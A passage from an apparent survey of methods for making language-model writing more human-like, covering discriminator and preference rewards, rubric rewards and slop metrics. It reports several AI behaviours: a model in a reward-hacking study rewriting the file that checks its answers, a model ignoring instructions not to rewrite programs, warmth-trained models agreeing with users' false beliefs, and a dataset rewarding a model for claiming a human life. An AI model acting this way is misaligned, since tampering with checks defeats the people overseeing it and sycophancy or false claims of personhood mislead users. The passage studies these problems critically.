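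The sum ranks these three stories in the same order. The two formulas differ more when every story in a group loses. The sum would still favour the most human-looking loser, but the product gives every loser zero, so the group has no effect on the model. This can waste a lot of computation early in training. VARL generates eight answers per prompt, and if each had a 2 per cent chance of winning, about 85 per cent of groups would contain no winner.

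The product and the sum also differ when an answer passes by cheating. If passing scores 1 and the discriminator gives the answer 0.01, the product is 0.01 but the sum is 1.01. Damani and colleagues tested this with an arithmetic game in which a model could rewrite the file that checked its answer. The product discouraged cheating much more reliably than the sum. When the task was repairing faulty programs, where most ways of passing the tests are legitimate, the choice of formula made little difference.

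Over many answers, the average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average discriminator score of the answers that pass, so the same proportional change in either has the same effect. A model that passes 20 per cent of the time with an average score of 0.5 earns 0.10, and so does one that passes 50 per cent of the time with an average score of 0.2. Training can therefore give up some correctness for a more human style, even though only correct answers earn any reward.

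### What an ideal discriminator measures

Suppose a discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and model texts and learns to separate them as well as possible. For a text with a given feature, it will output

h / (h + m)

where h is the share of human texts with that feature and m is the share of model texts with it. A feature that is equally common in both scores 0.5. One that the model uses five times as often as people do scores 1/6, or about 0.17.

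In the story experiment, for example, about 10 per cent of the human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of those from a model trained on the verifier alone. If the model's share is exactly 50 per cent and the discriminator considers only tone, an ominous story scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. Any other story scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, so training favours other tones.

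If the model overshoots and only 5 per cent of its stories are ominous, a retrained discriminator will give an ominous story 0.67 and any other story 0.49, and training will favour ominous stories again. A fixed detector would keep giving ominous stories 0.17 however rare they became. The retrained discriminator's two scores are equal only when the model matches the human rate, so in principle it does what Boggia wanted from calibration without anyone having to measure the rates in advance.

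The average score of the model's texts also measures how far they are from human writing as a body. With an ideal discriminator, it equals

1/2 − Δ/4, where Δ is the sum of (h − m)² / (h + m) over all possible features

Δ is called the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions match and 2 when they do not overlap, and the average score falls from 0.5 to 0 across that range. In the example with 50 per cent ominous stories, Δ is 0.38 and the average score is 0.40. Raising the average score therefore means reducing Δ.

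GAIL's objective corresponds to a related distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Damani and colleagues considered several alternatives and chose the plain probability because it always lies between 0 and 1. One alternative, the log odds, would have a negative average whenever the distributions differed. Multiplying that average by a higher pass rate would make it more negative, so the model would lose reward by being right more often.

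Real discriminators only approximate this ideal, and VARL needs several safeguards to keep training stable. The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the writing model starts to change. After that, the discriminator's training pauses whenever its accuracy on the latest texts reaches 80 per cent, since a discriminator that easily rejects everything the model writes gives the model little to learn from. Half of the discriminator's examples of model text are sampled from the whole training run. Without them, it could lose the ability to detect an old habit, and the model could return to that habit.

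The arithmetic game offers some evidence that retraining works as intended. Cheating rose around the thirtieth step of VARL training, then quickly fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work. The examples to imitate came from an OpenAI model, and a tenth of them also contained cheating.

### More human stories, and better ones?

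For the story experiment, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 highly rated stories from Reddit and then trained it further with different rewards. A Gemini model was the verifier during training. GPT-5.5 judged the results on 200 new prompts, with different instructions, so that a model could not score well just by learning the Gemini model's preferences.

VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean parity. Training on the verifier alone raised it slightly more, but the stories became much more alike. About 30 per cent of them were overwritten or too descriptive, compared with almost none of those by the human authors or the other models.

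To measure such changes, GPT-5.5 labelled every story on 15 features, including genre, tone, pacing and amount of dialogue. Diversity was the average entropy of these labels, which is highest when stories are spread evenly over the possible values. Distance from human writing was the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the percentages of model and human stories with each label. If the only labels for tone were "ominous" and "not ominous", and 50 per cent of the model's stories were ominous compared with 10 per cent of human stories, the distance for tone would be 0.4. VARL's stories were more diverse and closer to human stories than those from training with the verifier alone.

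Damani and colleagues also trained on the verifier with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. They tried three settings, and even the strongest left the stories less human-like than VARL's while also limiting the win rate. They suggest that the penalty acts on tokens, while the qualities they wanted belong to whole texts. A model can choose the same word as its starting model at almost every step and still write another ominous story.

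The discriminator-only version is the most useful test of whether human-like writing is also better, because it received no reward for beating the human story. Its stories stayed close to the human ones on the 15 features, but its win rate improved only marginally. Similarly, in program repair, training with the discriminator alone taught Qwen2.5 7B to make small edits like a human programmer's, but the programs passed their tests no more often. VARL raised the pass rate from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping the edits small. With the tests as the only reward, the model did about as well but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to.

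So imitating human work on these measures did little to improve the quality of the model's output, as judged by GPT-5.5 or by the tests. Most of the improvement came from the verifier, and the discriminator limited how much the style changed during training.

A classifier can reward quality directly if its two categories are good and bad text. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a "generator" writes deliberately bad Chinese greetings, for occasions such as the Spring Festival, and a "detector" learns to tell them from good ones, although the paper's description sounds like a contest between machine and human text. The contest between generator and detector produces instructions for an LLM judge, which then supplies the reward.

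Human evaluators rated 95 per cent of the trained model's greetings for popular occasions as acceptable, compared with 57.6 per cent for the original Qwen2.5 7B and 90 per cent after SFT. This is encouraging evidence that training for quality can work in a short, conventional form, but it doesn't show what happens when a model is rewarded for sounding human, which Wei and colleagues did not set out to test.

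### Why VARL says little about phrasing

VARL's story discriminator compared short descriptions of stories, not the stories themselves. A Gemini model wrote a description of each human or generated story, covering its plot, style, tone and other broad qualities. Two stories could have identical descriptions even if one of them contained "voice barely above a whisper" and a heroine called Elara, in which case the discriminator could not penalise either habit.

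Damani and colleagues chose this design because raw text encourages superficial matching. When they gave the discriminator full stories, it relied heavily on length. Length is an easy way to tell two sets of texts apart, but matching it doesn't improve the prose. The model changed the length of its stories in response, the discriminator adjusted, and the stories alternated between long and short. The verifier's reward was also lower than when the discriminator saw descriptions.

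The 15 features used to measure success also describe a story's broad character, much as the discriminator's descriptions do, so the improvement partly confirms that training matched the qualities it was designed to match. VARL might reduce stock phrases if a description happened to mention clichéd language, or if the discriminator received a list of each story's unusual word frequencies, but the experiment tested neither possibility. The results are evidence that a model's stories can become less uniform in tone and plot, but they provide little evidence about phrasing.

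To judge phrasing, a discriminator would need the actual words, as in TextGAIL, and training would have to stay stable over much longer texts. That stability seems hard to achieve. When Rosmine (2026) tried to extend TextGAIL in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, it did better than SFT with output limited to 64 tokens, but failed at 1,024 tokens because training was unstable, despite many modifications.

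### Distribution Fine Tuning

Rosmine, a machine-learning blogger, then developed a different method, Distribution Fine Tuning (DFT). SFT trains on one example at a time, whereas DFT is meant to bring a model's output as a whole closer to the training texts. Rosmine trained Qwen3 models on about 185,000 web documents, such as blog posts and news articles, and used three measures to compare their output with human documents:

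- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** uses another model to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its content. It adds the average similarity between pairs of human texts to the average similarity between pairs of model texts, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a human and a model text. The result is zero only if the two distributions match.
- **Judge score** is twice the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4 mini prefers the model's text to the human one. A score of 1 means that it prefers each equally often.
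- **Token distance** compares how often each token appears in the two sets of texts. It takes the difference in frequency for every token, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

The SFT figures in the table are unusually generous because Rosmine tried many training and sampling settings and kept the best result for each measure, even when no single setting could achieve all three. DFT used one fixed setting per model.

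| Model | Judge score | MMD (lower is better) | Token distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, best SFT | 0.27 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| 4B, DFT | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.0042 |
| 8B, best SFT | 0.37 | 0.041 | 0.0040 |
| 8B, DFT | 0.56 | 0.023 | 0.0031 |
| 14B, best SFT | 0.49 | 0.037 | 0.0039 |
| 14B, DFT | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.0036 |

DFT roughly halved the MMD at every size. The largest model's win rate against human text rose from about 25 to 40 per cent. A separate table gives the 14B DFT model a judge score of 0.73, equivalent to a win rate of about 37 per cent, so the exact gain is uncertain. Seven other judges also preferred DFT to SFT, but the relative improvement ranged from 11 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 142 per cent with an older Claude model.

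Token distance hardly changed, but it is a weak test for slop because very common tokens dominate it. In one SFT model, ten tokens, including "the", "is" and the full stop, accounted for 87 per cent of the squared distance. A model could use "delve" at 50 times the human rate with little effect on the score.

The clearest benefit of the classifier reward was that it removed a trade-off between two faults. The 14B SFT model wrote repetitively at low temperatures and inserted random characters from other writing systems, such as Chinese and Korean, into English text at high ones. The table shows the share of texts with each fault.

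| Source | Three sentences in a row starting with the same word | Stray non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| SFT, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1.0% |
| SFT, temperature 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
| SFT, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| SFT, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| DFT | 18.6% | 8.1% |

DFT repeats sentence openings about as often as people do, which SFT managed only at a temperature that put stray characters in more than a third of its texts. But 8.1 per cent of DFT's texts still contain stray characters, about 80 times the human rate, and a reader would immediately notice a Korean syllable in an English sentence. The fault barely changes the three main measures because it affects so few tokens. A detector may miss it too. Pangram labelled a sample of 100 DFT outputs as entirely human, though at this rate about eight of them would have contained stray characters.

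The judge score is also hard to interpret as a measure of quality. GPT-5.4 scored 1.96, meaning the judge chose its text over human writing in 98 per cent of comparisons, and Claude 4.6 scored 1.88. Rosmine warns that language models tend to favour text by language models, particularly their own. If a higher score meant better writing, ordinary assistants would write better than both DFT and the human authors. DFT scores closer to 1 than the assistants do, but treating 1 as the target makes the score a measure of resemblance to human text.

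Rosmine also reports that DFT removes the usual signs of AI writing. Among tokens that appeared in at least 2 per cent of outputs, the most overused was "file", at 5.7 times the human rate. The gap between two sets of human texts was almost as large, at 4.1 times, while GPT-5 used "corridors" at 45 times the human rate. This is a good result for common vocabulary, but the count leaves out rarer words and can't detect sentence patterns such as "it's not X, it's Y". The outputs had almost no surplus em dashes, partly because the prompts stated whether dashes were allowed. Most prompts also included an outline of the human document, with its facts and quotations, which gave the models much of their content.

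The biggest limitation is that Rosmine has not published the algorithm and instead offers to train other people's models with it as a service. Other researchers can try the public demonstration, but they can't repeat the training, find out whether it involves a discriminator, or trace the cause of the stray characters. All the figures come from the method's inventor, and language models made all the quality judgements.

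## What can preference data teach a model about sounding human?

Each example in preference data is a pair of texts with one marked as better. The data can therefore carry a judgement of quality, whereas a classifier of human and machine text learns only to tell the two apart. The preference may come from an annotator, an editor's corrections, votes on a website, or the researchers' decision that one kind of text should win. Training then favours whatever features tend to distinguish the preferred texts from the rejected ones, whether or not anyone intended it.

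### From pairs to a reward

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It is the formula given earlier, which uses only the difference between the two scores. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, write the training loss for a pair as

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x) and each r is the reward model's score for one text.

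Suppose an annotator prefers a plain story to an ornate one, but the reward model scores the plain story 0.5 and the ornate one 1.5. The formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 27 per cent, and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two scores, the probability rises to 73 per cent and the loss falls to 0.31. The gradient on the scores shrinks in proportion to one minus the probability, which falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

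A reward model learns from the difference between the scores of the two texts, so anything they share cancels out. If both stories have a heroine called Elara, the model doesn't learn from that pair to penalise the name. It also can't separate features that always occur together. If every preferred answer is both casual in tone and full of childhood memories, the data doesn't show which of the two to reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same limits because it uses the same formula with a different score, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model.

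### Casual answers over formal ones

Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, wanted chatbots to sound less stiff. They had one Llama 3 model write questions, on subjects from travel to quantum physics. Another was instructed to answer each question twice, once in the tone of a chat with a friend, with contractions, jokes and stories, and once in formal, professional language. They always labelled the casual answer as preferred. No person wrote or chose between the answers in the 10,884 examples, so the "human-like" answers are a language model's imitation of how people talk.

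They used DPO to train three open models on these pairs, which took less than four hours per model on two processors. They showed people answers from the trained and original models and asked which seemed more human. In 2,000 votes, people picked the trained model's answer about 90 per cent of the time for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and 80 per cent for Mistral Nemo. Most of the voters were high-school students who were not native English speakers. The original models also tended to use phrases such as "I am just a language model", so the votes may reflect those disclaimers as much as the tone.

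Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell by about 9 points for Llama and Mistral Nemo and 3 for Qwen. Results on knowledge and reasoning tests changed much less. Pairs like these can change a model's manner with little effort, but Çalık and Akkus asked voters only which answer sounded human, not which one they would rather have received.

### An editor's corrections

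Edits are a more direct source of judgements about quality. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses 1,282 paragraphs drafted by language models and revised by professional writers. The writers made about eight edits per passage, removing clichés, ornate description and needless explanation. The dataset includes a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version, and the edited version counts as the preferred one. Both versions follow the same instruction and share most of their wording, so the comparison is much less affected by unrelated differences than an ordinary one.

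The best of the resulting reward models was ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained it to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict the scores. They tested it on five sets of comparisons, four judged by experts and one by the public. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system agreed with the human verdict.

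| Pairs | Edit-trained model | Pangram (detector) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text and human text | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| Long texts, by AI or people | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Two human texts | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| Two chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 |

Pangram does not measure quality, and its respectable average comes mostly from comparisons in which experts preferred a human text to a machine one. Without those comparisons, shown in the first row, Pangram's average falls to 56 per cent and the edit-trained model's to 68. When both texts were human, Pangram did no better than chance. A reward for passing as human therefore tracks quality only where the human writing is better.

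Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the reward model to select revisions. For each of 100 drafts by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, they generated 20 revisions with a model trained on the writers' edits and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Nine experienced writers, whose rankings were not used for training, then ranked that revision against a random revision and the first draft. The selected revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when the scores differed by more than a point.

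However, choosing among 20 revisions gives a model little opportunity to exploit faults in the reward. Reinforcement learning would push the model much harder to exploit them, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did not try it. Their data also covers a limited range of quality because the improved paragraphs are repaired AI text, and the reward model did not fully learn to reward better human writing. For a later analysis, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, automatically scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, automatically scored 7.5. They based these scores on the writers' standing and did not have the individual paragraphs judged.

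### Stories that readers upvoted

Votes are much more plentiful than professional edits. Fein and colleagues built LitBench from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. Each pair contains two stories for the same prompt, and the preferred story is the one with more upvotes. LitBench has 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. Later research on reward models, such as *EnGRICH* (2026), uses the test set.

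Raw votes partly measure exposure, since an early story has longer to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also required at least ten upvotes per story and a difference of at least a quarter between the two. Even then, the preferred story was the longer one in 65 per cent of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained on pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65 per cent accuracy. With the timing rule but no correction for length, it reached 70 per cent but strongly preferred longer stories.

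The best Bradley–Terry reward model, based on Llama 8B, matched the votes in 78 per cent of test pairs, compared with 73 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest untrained judge. Its success carried over only weakly to machine-written stories. OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowdworkers compared the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They chose the highest-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lowest-scoring 41 per cent.

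Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had a twist, wordplay or surprising humour, while the losers felt dry or confusing. These are sensible preferences, but they reflect one forum's taste. Because people wrote both stories in every pair, phrases that only models overuse rarely distinguish a winner from a loser. This may help explain why training with a LitBench reward model produced the "galactic" stories that Dynalize penalised.

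### Removing the easy clues

A reward model can score well on a benchmark by spotting errors without being able to judge style. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems to product manuals, and annotators scored them from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. The benchmark excludes texts with factual mistakes or serious grammatical errors, and pairs that differ greatly in length. At least two of three annotators had to agree on which text in a pair was better.

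Four ordinary reward models, which output a single score, averaged 52.7 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9 per cent. The abstract contrasts these averages with 81.8 per cent for "generative" reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. That figure is for the best of three such models on the English pairs alone. The same model scored 73.3 per cent on the Chinese pairs. The other two scored between 50 and 63 per cent, and the average over all three models and both languages is about 65 per cent.

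Reasoning is a doubtful explanation for the best model's success. LLM judges that reasoned at length did no better here than those that didn't, and in LitBench, training a generative reward model to reason before judging lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent. Something else in the best model's training may be responsible.

Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varied by genre. One ordinary reward model chose correctly in 18.2 per cent of Chinese poetry pairs and 61.5 per cent of Chinese role-playing pairs. Much of this variation could be noise. Almost every score for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one-eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs, so 18.2 per cent would mean two correct. Two of the four ordinary models also have identical English results in every genre, probably because of a copying error. The broader finding is more reliable, since the best ordinary model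 reached only 62.6 per cent in English. A reward that fits annotators' views of accuracy and safety may be of very little help in judging which of two competent texts is better written.

### Rubrics that put experts first

Training is unlikely to produce good writing if the reward doesn't distinguish it from bad writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), a team led from Meta, tried to correct the reward using existing expert writing. They call their method RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics).

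Researchers first tested how existing AI judges rate machine-written prose. They removed one section from a well-written academic paper, had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length, and asked those models which version was better. The judges chose the machine's version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they used rubrics from a standard prompt, they chose the machine's version every time. Training a model on these judges' preferences would push it further from expert prose, as would training it with the reward models that score GPT-4's stories above human ones.

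RL-XAR changes the rubrics until the expert comes out ahead:

1. The researchers split an expert text into a context and a continuation, and a language model writes its own continuation.
2. A second model follows a "meta-prompt", a set of instructions for writing rubrics, and produces a rubric for that context without seeing the expert's continuation.
3. A judge scores both continuations against the rubric.
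4. An optimiser, also a language model, sees the average gap between the expert and model scores and the cases where the expert did badly. It then rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the gap.

The expert text is always the preferred one in each pair, so no annotators are needed. The optimiser might find some trivial sign of human authorship, so the researchers told it to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". They also limited the length of the meta-prompt so that it couldn't keep adding criteria.

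In a trial with 13 papers, eight for learning and five for checking, the first rubrics gave human-written sections an average score of 3.4 and machine-written ones 7.6. After seven rounds, the human-written sections averaged 5.0 and the machine-written ones 2.7. The early rubrics were checklists of the paper's claims and results, so they favoured sections that summarised the whole paper. The later ones rewarded writers for including only what belongs in the section.

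Li and colleagues then used the rubrics as the reward for training Qwen3.5 27B to write three kinds of text: missing sections of computer-science papers, continuations of stories by prize-winning authors, and sections of highly rated Wikipedia articles. A larger Qwen model scored the outputs during training, and GPT-5.6 scored them in the final test. The scores below are scaled so that the human original gets 10.

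| Task | Before training | After RL-XAR | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

These figures overstate the trained model's performance, because it was trained on most of the rubrics used to score it. For papers, the researchers made three sets of rubrics, trained on the first two and kept the third for testing. On the third set, the model's score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, which only equals that of Claude Opus 5.5. For stories, there was no held-out set.

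The paper experiment also shows that training a model to satisfy one set of rubrics can make it worse on another. After the first round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the first set, better than the human authors. On the second set, which targeted its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before training. A developer with only the first set would have missed this decline, which training on both sets repaired.

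The results were weakest for Wikipedia. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge used in training was too weak, and they found that a smaller judge, Qwen3.5 27B itself, ranked machine text above human text for both stories and Wikipedia. The task may also be a poor fit, because the model received only a title and a section heading, and it can't make up for facts it doesn't know by selecting material better or writing more concisely.

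Some evidence suggests that the rubrics measure writing quality, not just human authorship. When the researchers grouped human papers by how well written they were, the gap over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for the best group, 0.95 for the middle group and 0.37 for the worst. If the rubrics detected only authorship, there would be no reason to expect that order. But even the worst group outscored the model, so authorship may account for part of the gap.

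The evidence from human readers is thin. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. The sections were from their own papers, which they knew well, but they had designed the method and might have recognised the qualities it rewards. They did not compare the trained model's writing with the human originals or with writing from stronger models.

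The rubrics also missed some obvious differences from human style. Li and colleagues counted these in the stories and tried a second reward, computed by ordinary code, for matching the human text on features such as sentence length and punctuation. They multiplied this reward by the rubric reward.

| Stories | Human | Before training | Rubrics only | Rubrics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
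| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubrics alone tripled the rubric score, but sentences went from too short to much too long. Adding the code reward brought sentence length and semicolon use back near the human figures without lowering the rubric score. The two rewards complement each other because a judge can assess whether a scene makes sense and code can count semicolons exactly. Human authors used far more dashes than any version of the model did, so a rule against dashes would have made the model's stories less like the originals.

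### When "human-like" means warm

In RL-XAR, resembling a human means writing like an expert. In the casual-answer dataset, it means sounding like a friend. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, studied whether users want the second. Their measure, HumT, uses the small language model GPT-2 to compute

log(probability of the text after "He said" or "She said" / probability of the text after "It said")

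The measure gives "Hello!" a positive score, because people say hello more often than things do, and gives a piece of computer code a negative one. It captures only tone. Higher scores correlated with language typical of close relationships (0.87) and, less strongly, with warmth (0.45). They also correlated with language typical of people of low status.

Across five large collections of human preferences, the preferred answers scored as less human-sounding on average. The differences were small, about 4 per cent in the collection with the widest gap. For greetings, the preferred answers scored as more human-sounding, but that difference was not statistically significant. Tone may not fully explain the preferences, because in several of the published examples the answer that sounded less human also came from a stronger model. In one, GPT-4 gave instructions for an animation, while Falcon 40B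 only asked for more context.

Cheng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the answer with the lower score. Annotators preferred the new model's answers for 40 per cent of prompts and the original's for 36 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Some liked the original for being friendly. Others found the new version "less wordy", or objected to an AI apologising when it can't feel sorry. An answer can sound more human without being the one people want, so these findings are consistent with the 90 per cent votes for casual answers.

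Warmth may also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and had each reply rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten replies raised the error rates of five models, including GPT-4o, by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models more often agreed with it (sycophancy), and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

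Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so the loss of accuracy comes from warmth rather than fine-tuning in general. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. In their summary, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent, which describes the worst cases rather than the average.

This evidence bears only indirectly on preference rewards, because Ibrahim and colleagues used example answers and no reward model. A reward for warmth would push models in the same direction, but how far is not known. Çalık and Akkus did not measure sycophancy in their casual models either. Ordinary preference data might even offer some protection if users do favour a cooler tone.

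### Separating style from personhood

The casual-answer dataset has a more direct fault, because some of its pairs reward a model for inventing a human life and penalise it for honestly disclosing that it is an AI, as well as teaching the intended change of tone. The answering model was told that it was a human and had no need to mention being an AI. One preferred answer passes on advice from the speaker's grandmother, and another assures someone struggling to meditate that the speaker has "been there too". In many of the rejected answers, the model says that it is a language model.

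A model can sound casual without claiming to be a person. In the same dataset, a preferred answer to a question about daily routines explains in a chatty way that the speaker is "just a chatbot". Developers could therefore label style and claimed personhood separately. In one set of pairs, both answers would be casual, but only the rejected one would claim to have a grandmother. In another, both would be honest that the model has no grandmother, and the preferred one would be more casual. Whatever two answers share cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the first set would teach honesty about being a machine and the second would teach tone.

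Labelling the traits separately may not keep them separate in the trained model. The warm replies in the Oxford experiment were supposed to keep the content of the originals, but the models trained on them became less accurate. A developer who rewards a friendlier style would still have to test whether the model now agrees with users' false beliefs, especially when the user is sad.

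## Do readers find the resulting text better?

After training a model to avoid certain phrases, a developer can check the result by counting those phrases, asking an LLM judge or giving the text to people. Counting shows whether the phrases are gone, but readers have to judge whether the text has improved, and they often disagree with one another and with LLM judges.

### What slop scores measure

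The copy-editors Shaib and colleagues recruited barely agreed on which texts were slop, but they agreed much more about some specific faults. On a measure of agreement that accounts for rare labels, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.75 for factual errors, 0.55 for thin content and only 0.24 for irrelevance, which was also the strongest predictor of the slop label. The editors may all have disliked irrelevant text but disagreed about which sentences were irrelevant.

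In news articles, the best predictors of the "slop" label were tone, incoherence, bias and irrelevant or thin content, while in short answers to search queries they were factual errors and poor structure. When Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the label automatically, measures of sentence structure worked best, with a modest AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. Measures of vocabulary did worse, so a phrase list probably misses most of what made the editors call a text slop.

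Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, measured only what software can count. They had 18 models write emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages for 112 tasks, up to ten times each, and gave every model a score:

0.35 × excess length + 0.30 × repeated openings + 0.20 × uniform paragraphs + 0.15 × stock constructions

Each part ranges from 0 to 100. "Repeated openings" measures how often a model starts its answers to one task with the same five words. The last two parts compare the model's writing with human writing from before ChatGPT.

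Kimi K2.6 had the lowest score, 21.1, and Mistral Large the highest, 40.6. Roongta and colleagues had chosen the weights themselves, so they repeated the ranking with 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large ranked worst with 97 per cent of the sets and Kimi K2.6 ranked best with 58 per cent, but no set reproduced the full order. When they resampled the tasks instead, only Mistral Large's position was certain.

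Even a stable SlopBench ranking might not match what readers dislike. In email, for example, the most common opening was usually a greeting to the recipient, which is correct practice. Roongta and colleagues also asked visitors to a website which of two outputs was sloppier. The visitors' ratings had almost no correlation with the SlopBench scores (−0.07), but the uncertainty ranged from −0.52 to 0.41. In a simulation, 18 equally sloppy models produced nearly as wide a spread of ratings as the real ones. Nobody yet knows whether a model with a lower SlopBench score seems less sloppy to people.

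### Habits that make text harder to read

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) make the best case that some AI writing habits do more than annoy readers. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, they looked for constructions that earlier experiments had linked to extra reading effort.

| Construction | Example | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, which slows reading |
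| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Readers must work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | Readers must reclassify the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The mismatch can make readers reanalyse the sentence |
| Long dependency | A subject far from its verb | Readers must hold the first word in memory |
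| Rare word pair | "reader-patience" | Unexpected words take longer to read |

All of these are grammatical, and "the job you hate" will trouble nobody. The concern is a text that contains many of them.

Clark and colleagues collected chats, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models. Compared with human writing, all nine of the more advanced models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects with verbs such as "eat". Most also used longer gaps between grammatically linked words, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses without "that". The human texts were only rough matches, and the study used film and television subtitles in place of human chats.

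For a closer comparison, the researchers used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, producing a paraphrase with roughly the same content. The paraphrases generally contained fewer of the difficult constructions, so the models could usually have written something simpler. Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, and would probably do the same to human prose. But text from the Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3 changed little, so this tendency can't explain the whole effect. Within the Olmo family, the effect was larger for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model, and largest for the model trained for reasoning.

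Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code is responsible, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person could follow them, and limits on length encourage compression. They tested part of this idea by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 1.5B to turn structured descriptions of events into correct sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model omit an optional "that" in over 98 per cent of cases, whereas people keep or drop the word depending on context. The model also began omitting it after "sure" and "so", which the training had not covered.

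Excess length has the largest weight in SlopBench, but training a model hard against padding could produce the denser grammar that Clark and colleagues consider difficult.

Clark and colleagues tested no readers. They showed that models overuse constructions known to make reading harder, but not how much harder these make a real document to read. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, although their reading times are also predictions. They trained a model on recordings of people's eye movements and applied it to 496 news articles and GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites of them. The predicted time per word was 233.4 milliseconds for the rewrites and 229.9 for the originals. But the rewrites were shorter, so their total predicted reading time was 115.6 seconds, compared with 117.1 for the originals. The model's average error for a text was about 15 milliseconds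 per word, four times the difference it found, although random errors would largely cancel over so many pairs. If the estimate is right, the rewriting makes ordinary news only very slightly slower to read per word.

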